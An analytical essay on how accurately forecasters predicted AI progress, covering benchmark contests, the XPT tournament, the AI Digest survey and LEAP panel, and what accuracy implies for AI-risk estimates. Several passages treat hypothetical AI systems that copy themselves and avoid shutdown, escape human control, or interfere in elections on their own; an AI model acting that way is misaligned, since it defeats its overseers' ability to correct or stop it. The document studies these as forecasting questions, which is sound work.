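Steinhardt's research group ran its 2021 contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would have on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two were MATH and MMLU, the second of which is a set of multiple-choice exams that run from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two were vision tests, one on recognising actions in videos and one on recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system.

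*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first year's forecasts from an AI forecasting contest with the results. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on the video test and somewhat slower on altered images.

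The forecasts for MATH missed partly through bad luck. Minerva, the model responsible for the miss, came out on the day the forecasts fell due, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecasters look much better. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express.

Neither excuse explains much of the error. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was even further off on MATH than the Hypermind crowd. He replied that he would probably have allowed for higher scores with better software, but he was 90% sure he would still have put the chance of a score above 50.3% at less than 5%. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026, using software without those limits. The group gave about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached that score in 2022.

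A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that researchers had tried very few models on MATH by mid-2021, so there was little evidence about how hard it would be. Scores on new tests had also jumped before. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best result rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction. Someone who knew this history could have given a big jump on MATH more than a 5% chance without knowing anything about Minerva, though the commenter admitted to reasoning with hindsight.

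Machine-learning researchers might not have done better. Steinhardt himself had thought the forecasters were expecting a lot of progress on MATH, and he suspects that most researchers in the field would have expected less than he did. This is only his impression, because nobody had collected those researchers' forecasts.

In July 2022, 17 days after Minerva came out, Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, which he graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score a year later was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Both were near the middle of his forecasts. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU for the second year running. Steinhardt had publicly warned, when their median was 72.5%, that combining the methods of two existing models should already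 give about 74%.

Hypermind's forecasters missed the first time because they didn't foresee a jump, but the second miss looks more like they failed to adapt to one. However, one participant wondered whether Hypermind's figures included old forecasts that people had never updated, which would make the crowd look slower to adapt than its active members were.

Two good results are also weak evidence that the Metaculus crowd can be trusted. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* examines a separate set of AI questions, most of which came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The crowd narrowly beat chance on these questions, and it did worse than it usually does on questions with numerical answers, despite the prize money. Forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those made less than a year ahead. Some of the questions were poor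 measures of AI progress. For example, the number of new papers in a subfield over six months may depend mainly on when conferences take place.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT was slower and more elaborate. Its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions, first in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists and later in mixed groups, before forecasting again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

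When the Forecasting Research Institute graded the 38 questions with known answers, the largest surprises were about AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to four results. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last row is about AI systems performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists' probability divided by superforecasters' |
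|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The results surprised both groups, but surprised the superforecasters more. If the four results were independent, the likelihood ratio would favour the specialists by about 65 to one. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, and two were about mathematics, so the combined ratio is higher than the two to four that a single result would give, but probably much lower than 65.

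Some of the specialists' advantage may have come from hearing sooner about Minerva, which came out close to the deadline for the first round of forecasts. Steinhardt notes that in that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. They raised their forecasts in the later round, though not to the specialists' level, and one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

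Over all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be luck. The specialists lost ground on climate technology, where everyone expected too much:

- The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50. It cost $7.50.
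- Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

The specialists expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, both in AI and in hydrogen and carbon capture. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to general optimism about technology, as well as to knowledge of machine learning.

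Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat either a no-change rule or a trend rule, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

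More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%, so a "yes" would favour the specialists by nine to one, while a "no" would barely distinguish between the groups.

### Forecasts for 2025

The 421 volunteers in the AI Digest survey came mainly from X and a newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, reports that 73% had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

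The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
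| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

After the misses of 2022, the forecasts in the first five rows look impressive. The median was almost exactly right on two tests, fairly close on two more, and far too low only on Cybench. Respondents could also add an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across all seven questions, about 77% of these intervals contained it, close to the intended 80%, but for revenue only 58% did.

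The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but partly by luck. Partway through the survey, the announcement of o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors roughly cancelled out in the overall median.

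On Cybench, some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these would draw attention to how useful their models could be for hacking. Others thought the tasks sounded hard and paid little attention to how fast scores were already rising.

The error in the revenue forecasts is harder to excuse. The starting figure was out of date, because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within the year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents expected AI to transform the world within a few years, yet they underestimated its sales by nearly half and greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

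The survey also included forecasts of the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise during 2025, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. The ratings are a company's judgement of its own products, so they are a weaker test than a benchmark score, and much weaker than a count of actual attacks.

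The forecast for weapons was low partly because respondents overlooked half of OpenAI's rule. Many doubted that a model could help experts invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the level also rises if a model gives meaningful help to people with only basic training, which they did not expect within a year. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, describes a similar error. According to Epoch AI's summary, superforecasters and biology specialists both drastically underestimated how much the models could help. Expertise in biology evidently did not prevent the mistake, perhaps because the hard part was predicting what the models could do.

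Forecasts of the same year could also overestimate the pace of progress, as Lifland and Kokotajlo found when they graded their scenario, *AI 2027*. The survey's median respondent predicted benchmark scores more accurately than the scenario did. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

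### LEAP and the Millennium Prize problems

In August and September 2025, LEAP's organisers asked its panel how likely AI was to solve an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, or to help substantially in solving one. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one since the prize began in 2000.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median specialist gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and that superforecasters gave much the same answers. Specialists disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

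On 8 September 2026, about a year later, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

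The medians were far too low as forecasts about mathematics, but the panel was forecasting something slightly different. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. Nobody had published a solution by the end of 2025, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". Mayland allowed for this delay and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

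The rules have odd effects on the scores. For 2027, Mayland's Brier score will be 0.0004 and the median specialist's 0.01, so the specialist will score worse for being too optimistic about AI. For 2030, if the Clay Institute accepts one of the solutions in time, Mayland will score 0.36 and the median specialist 0.64. If the institute takes about seven years, as it did with the only earlier solution, Mayland will score 0.16 and the specialist 0.04, and the specialist will look like the better forecaster. Alpöge released computer code instead of an ordinary paper, so the two-year wait for the Riemann hypothesis may not have begun.

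We can learn more from the panel's written reasons than from its scores. Panellists who gave low probabilities had two main arguments. One was the two-year rule, which was a good argument. The other was that current language models could never do such work, because it needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or an entirely new kind of AI system. That argument failed within 15 months. If two panellists both answered 5% for 2030, each relying on a different one of these arguments, they will get identical scores.

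Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half, and press reports later suggested it was Navier–Stokes. This prediction influenced Mayland more than anything else. Hassabis's date was about two months too early and he was wrong about which company would succeed, but he was right about the problem. Most of the panel would have made more accurate forecasts if they had given his prediction more weight.

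Other crowds also expected slower progress than occurred. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that just before the announcement, Metaculus forecast that the hypothesis would be resolved around 2035. As recently as July, the forecast had been in the 2040s. He acknowledges that many of those forecasts were probably old, so active forecasters may have expected an earlier date, though not one close to 2026. Another Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), required an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

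Traders may then have overreacted to the proof. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, traders on a prediction market had put the chance that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be solved before 2028 at 5%, and within a week they raised it to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the rise was too large.

### How the panel revised

LEAP's forecasts about programming went out of date even faster. In late 2025 the median specialist expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a commenter noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and that the four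 best earlier models had together already solved three of them.

By spring 2026 the panel's forecasts had become somewhat bolder. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Answers were on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The table below shows how the averages changed among the 264 specialists and superforecasters who answered both times, along with the public's averages.

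| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the specialists, and the gap between the two groups roughly halved. Their top answer changed from a "technology of the decade", comparable to credit cards, in 2025 to a "technology of the century" in 2026. However, about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

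Recent events supported the direction of these revisions, but the revisions can't be scored until 2040, and then only against someone's opinion of how important AI has become. One of LEAP's broadest questions, about the pace of progress, also depends on opinion. Murphy and colleagues report that panellists predicted whether the average panellist in 2030 will call progress slow, moderate or rapid. Specialists gave "rapid" an average chance of 23%. A forecaster who is right about AI could still lose points by wrongly predicting what other panellists will think of its progress.

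### Who has been scored twice?

Very few named people made AI forecasts in more than one of these periods that have since been graded. Kokotajlo and Lifland are the clearest cases. In 2021, Lifland forecast far too little progress on the MATH benchmark. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, later forecast somewhat too much AI progress. As with Kokotajlo, errors in both directions are evidence against a constant bias, but they might also come from someone who was surprised once and then overcorrected. Because the later forecasts were joint, Lifland's own part in them is hard to judge.

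Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were good, but there were only two, and he had not registered any for the year before, when he says he would have been wrong. Samotsvety has a graded forecast from 2021, but the group's later risk estimates cannot be graded yet. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the AI Digest survey, and Peter Wildeford, who often ranks highly in forecasting contests, came 14th. Those rankings cover only one year, and a single trend affected most of the answers.

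Surveys of specialists have mostly reached new people each time. AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers the same questions in 2016 and 2022, but only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Nobody can yet correlate people's accuracy on AI before a change of regime with their accuracy after it, as Karvetski and colleagues did from one tournament season to the next. LEAP could eventually make this possible because it surveys the same panel repeatedly, but most of its questions have not yet resolved.

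### The pattern of errors

Forecasters did best just after a jump in AI performance. Steinhardt made his good forecasts within weeks of Minerva's release, and the AI Digest respondents who knew about o3 were closer on FrontierMath than those who did not. The least accurate forecasts were made just before a jump, as with MATH in 2021 and LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025. The date of a forecast can therefore matter as much as the forecaster's ability, so a fair comparison of forecasters has to use forecasts from the same weeks.

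Whether forecasts were too high or too low depended on the kind of question. People most often underestimated what language models would be able to do, especially in mathematics, programming and biology. They overestimated changes that needed new factories and equipment, such as carbon capture, and changes in what the public cares about. An important exception is revenue, which grew much faster than people expected even though it depends on customers as well as on the models. Nearly all the large underestimates happened because language models kept improving quickly, so they are fewer independent errors than they appear to be.

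Differences between groups were smaller and less stable. In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the specialists did, so someone relying on that record might adjust the superforecasters' forecasts towards faster progress. By spring 2026 the difference had reversed on some questions. The median superforecaster expected AI systems to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median specialist expected this by 2030. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median year for it was 2047 and the specialists' was 2050. Applying the 2022 correction to these forecasts would make the superforecasters' dates even earlier, although they were already earlier than the specialists'.

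## Does accuracy about AI progress show whose risk estimates to believe?

The XPT's organisers collected short-run and long-run forecasts from the same people, partly to see whether those who forecast the near future well share a view of the long-run risks. So far they don't. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions with known answers and correlated participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

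Within the XPT, the more accurate participants were not noticeably less worried about AI than the rest. This undercuts a popular argument for low risk estimates, which is that the most accurate forecasters are the least worried. The argument relies on the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters, who earned their title on other questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the XPT's median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists.

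The XPT's results also weaken the opposite argument, that better forecasters see more risk from AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament points out that some of the strongest performers in the blogger Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, including Samotsvety and Metaculus, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admits that the sample is tiny and that these forecasters may share views because they belong to the same community. The XPT had 169 participants, so it is better evidence.

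### What a correlation near zero can hide

Luck in the accuracy scores would weaken any observed correlation between skill and worry, so a real link could still exist. Suppose lasting skill accounts for 2.5% of the variation in scores on a single question. With 38 independent questions, the reliability of the average score is then about 0.49, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.21. If the 38 questions contain only about ten independent surprises, reliability falls to 0.20 and the same correlation would appear as about 0.14. In that case the test would miss the link more often than not, because with 169 participants a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant.

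The participants were also too similar in accuracy for a sensitive test. The organisers had chosen all of them for past accuracy or expertise, and only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group from the worst.

The mix of subjects could also hide a link between accuracy and concern about AI risk. Few of the 38 questions were about AI. Someone who expected fast technological progress would have gained points on AI and lost them on hydrogen and carbon capture. If such people also worry more about AI, a positive correlation between worry and accuracy on the AI questions could cancel a negative one on the climate questions.

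The risk estimates may also depend on how the question is worded. Another commenter on the announcement cites a survey in which members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the wording probably affected tournament participants less, because they were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but the groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, so even a much smaller effect would matter.

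A strong correlation between accuracy about AI progress and risk estimates would not have shown whose estimates to believe either, because it would show only what accurate forecasters believe about 2100. If the most accurate participants had been the most worried, they might have been accurate because they followed AI closely, and worried because the people they followed were worried.

### Both sides expected much the same near future

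Short-run questions can show which of two forecasters is more accurate only if the forecasters give different answers. According to a passage from the XPT report quoted by a third commenter, the participants most and least concerned about AI showed "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators". More questions on which the two groups agree would not show which is more accurate.

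The AI Digest survey similarly found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate about 2025. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think the benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. This view of benchmarks is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

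The design of the tests gives Erdil's side some support. RE-Bench tasks, for example, have quick, clear feedback and involve little parallel work, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. The steep rise in AI companies' revenue is evidence against Erdil's side, since customers presumably pay for systems that are useful outside tests. But a forecaster could be right about the scores and wrong about how useful the systems would be, or the reverse.

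Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) anticipated this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the XPT began. They write that short-run questions resolve fast but "are of debatable relevance" to long-run risk. They suggest using clusters of short-run questions that are each closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to one another.

They also suggest scoring people on how well they predict other skilled forecasters' answers, which takes days instead of decades. In the XPT, participants who were better at this gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This is at best modest evidence for the lower estimates. Most participants' estimates were low, so someone who also gave low estimates could predict the others' answers just by assuming that they agreed.

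### How far do the AI surprises favour the specialists?

The specialists and superforecasters disagreed about four AI results, from MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad. If those results were independent, the likelihood ratio would favour the specialists by about 65 to one. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups' views of AI progress would then be 98.5% confident in the specialists' view.

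But suppose all four results depended on whether language models would improve quickly, which the specialists thought was 30% likely and the superforecasters 10%. Suppose also that both groups gave each result an 80% chance if improvement was rapid and no chance otherwise. The specialists would then have given each result a 24% chance and the superforecasters 8%, close to their actual averages of 24.6% and 9.7%. The probability of all four happening would be 0.3 × 0.8⁴, or 12.3%, for the specialists and 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or 4.1%, for the superforecasters. That ratio is three to one, as it would be for one result or 40.

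Because the four results were so closely related, the right figure is probably much closer to 3 than to 65. At 3 to 1, someone who started with equal confidence in both views should be 75% confident in the specialists' view of AI progress.

A likelihood ratio also compares only the two views we put into it. Again assuming the results were independent, someone who had given each of the four a 60% chance would have beaten the specialists by about 65 to one, the same margin by which the specialists beat the superforecasters.

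### From benchmarks to catastrophe

These ratios are about how fast AI improves on tests. Three more questions separate test scores from the risk of catastrophe:

- Can an AI system with high scores do equally difficult work in the real world?
- Will systems that can do such work escape human control, or will people misuse them on a large scale?
- Will the result be a catastrophe, or damage that people manage to contain?

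Suppose a reader starts with no opinion about which group is nearer the truth on any of these, and thinks a group that is nearer at one step has a 70% chance of being nearer at the next. If she then becomes 98.5% confident that the specialists are nearer on benchmarks, she should be 69% confident that they are nearer on real-world capability (0.985 × 0.7 + 0.015 × 0.3). The table repeats this calculation for the remaining steps.

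| Question | Confidence in the specialists, starting at 65 to 1 | Confidence in the specialists, starting at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress | 98.5% | 75% |
| Real-world capability | 69% | 60% |
| Loss of control or misuse | 58% | 54% |
| Catastrophe | 53% | 52% |

By the last step, the choice between odds of 65 to one and three to one hardly changes the reader's estimate. If she gives the XPT's two medians for extinction by AI equal weight, her estimate is 1.69%. Treating accuracy on benchmarks as accuracy about extinction would raise it to 2.96% at 65 to one, or 2.35% at three to one. Going through the steps raises it only to 1.77% or 1.73%, respectively.

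The 70% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 90%, the reader ends up 75% or 63% confident in the specialists on catastrophe, and her estimate rises to about 2.3% or 2.0%. A high figure would make sense if one ability, such as a good understanding of AI systems, helped with every step. That ability probably helps with the first step, but the last depends more on politics, medicine and how hard it is to kill people in remote places, and machine-learning researchers have no obvious advantage on those questions.

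Benchmarks can't settle some disagreements about AI risk. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral. Definitions alone can change an estimate a lot. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a later study thinks AI is perhaps five times as likely to cause some kind of extremely bad outcome as to cause extinction.

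Fast progress can also raise a risk estimate without making anyone more trustworthy, for instance by leaving less time to make the systems safe. LEAP's median specialist puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A reader who accepts both figures, ignores the possibility of moderate progress, and thinks rapid progress is 25% likely would estimate the risk at 2%. If she then sees results that are three times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, she should raise the chance of rapid progress to 50% and her risk estimate to 3%. Someone who also started at 25% but whose figures were 0.1% and 0.2% would go from 0.125% to 0.15% on the same evidence. Both can conclude from the results that AI is improving quickly, but they still can't tell which pair of figures is right.

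### Why didn't debate bring the groups together?

If the groups disagreed because each lacked some of the other's evidence, discussion should have narrowed the gap. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the XPT did not materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody could soon prove them wrong.

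As evidence for their explanation, the researchers point out that the participants most convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones. Those forecasts would also make sense if the participants believed that the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet. It is harder to dismiss the researchers' other observation, that the same participants overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates of AI risk would be. The researchers could check that error, although misjudging other people's opinions is different from misjudging AI.

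Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in the comments on the announcement. One says that written threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects. Another says they often waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by then. A third suspects that strong team identities made people stubborn.

### A second attempt, with 22 people

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more contact between the sides. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and several had strong public forecasting records. The labels are relative, since one sceptic wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the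 project and the typical concerned participant 31. They held regular video calls in pairs and had to summarise each other's positions.

Afterwards both groups could describe each other's arguments well, but they still disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the policy response to AI that spring, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

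Misunderstanding therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The study can't rule out that participants were defending positions they already held, particularly as the organisers chose them because they disagreed.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates as much as possible. The researchers selected 33 of about 250 ideas for ten-minute forecasts and developed a few for about an hour's work each. Participants gave the probability of each event and their estimate of catastrophe risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each participant's risk estimate would have to be if it didn't happen.

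This last step uses the rule that someone's current estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that would raise her estimate to 28%, then she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't happen, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20. By the same rule, a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently think that any question has more than a 10% chance of raising their estimate to 1%.

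The table gives the groups' medians for five of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't have to satisfy the rule exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if yes / if no: concerned | Risk if yes / if no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
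| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction by AI at least a 5% chance | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

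The question in the first row narrowed the gap between the groups the most, but only slightly. The researchers give the example of two participants: Yael, from the concerned group, who put the risk at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, who put it at 0.2%. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so they would disagree more. If evaluators don't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Weighted by how likely the pair think each result is, the expected gap shrinks by about one percentage point, or roughly 5% of the original gap.

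Each group expected to learn most from a change of mind on its own side. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether leading AI safety researchers would become less worried. The typical sceptic would not react at all if those researchers became less worried. Participants were probably treating a change of mind by people whose reasoning they trust as a sign of good new evidence, rather than planning to copy their peers.

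Answers to questions about ordinary AI progress would have barely changed either group's risk estimates, as the row on computer code shows for the sceptics. Faster US economic growth would not have changed the typical estimate on either side. The sceptics wanted evidence of harmful behaviour. An AI deciding by itself to interfere in an election, for example, would have raised their median estimate from about 0.1% to 1% or more, but they gave that event less than a 1% chance.

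These planned updates may not match how people will actually change their estimates. The concerned group's median risk estimate if AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first, was 37% after ten minutes' thought, well above their starting estimate, and 17% after about an hour's, well below it. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, but some lowered theirs during the project because governments had begun to take notice.

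### Where the disagreement lies

The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. If only AI that powerful could cause the catastrophe, we can divide each group's final risk estimate by these figures to estimate roughly the risk once such systems exist, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Nearly all of the gap remains, so even complete agreement about capabilities in 2100 would leave the groups far apart on risk.

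The two groups differed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics expected robots to improve slowly and some important tasks to keep needing people. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that humans would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would have goals that led them to kill everyone, or could do so if they tried.

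The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of them within 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. For the period before 2100, the figures were 35% and 7.6%. Timing therefore explains part of the disagreement. If AI advances much faster than the sceptics expected, some of the danger they assigned to later centuries may come in this one.

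The underlying disagreement was about method. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to AI, and that the arrival of a more intelligent species had often been fatal to others. Superforecasters may owe some of their accuracy to the sceptics' approach, but they achieved it in periods when that approach suited the questions. The two groups disagree about whether it suits AI.

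### A question that has come true

The deadline for nearly all the questions is 2030, but one of the events in the table has already happened. The mathematics question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any unsolved problem from the Millennium Prize list or David Hilbert's 1900 list. It requires only that a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, judge that people found the key pieces of a solution by prompting an AI system, whereas LEAP's version depends on the Clay Institute. Two results from 2026 fit that description. Daily Baltic reports that OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and Williams reports that Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, with a proof that computers have checked.

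The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the likelihood ratio favours the sceptics by two to one. Anyone who chooses between risk estimates by accuracy about AI progress should now move towards the sceptics' 0.12%, whereas the four XPT results would have moved them towards the specialists' higher estimates. Two to one is weak evidence, especially from ten-minute forecasts by small groups. But the sceptics expected more from AI in mathematics and were far less worried about catastrophe, so people who are right about AI's abilities do not always give high estimates of risk.

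The participants did not expect the answer to matter much. They forecast that a solution would leave the typical sceptic's risk estimate at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the typical concerned participant's at 20% instead of 23.8%.

It is too early to add up the groups' scores on the other questions. A question about whether something will happen "by 2030" can resolve yes as soon as it happens, but can't resolve no until the deadline. Any tally made before then will contain too many yeses and favor the group that gave higher probabilities, which in most rows of the table is the concerned group.

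## How can an old record be given a weight?

Anyone judging AI forecasters today usually has a long record from an earlier regime and a short one from the present. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they have a large old trial of a drug and a small new one, and so do economists after a structural break. They have developed several ways to give old evidence less than full weight, each based on a different assumption about what has changed.

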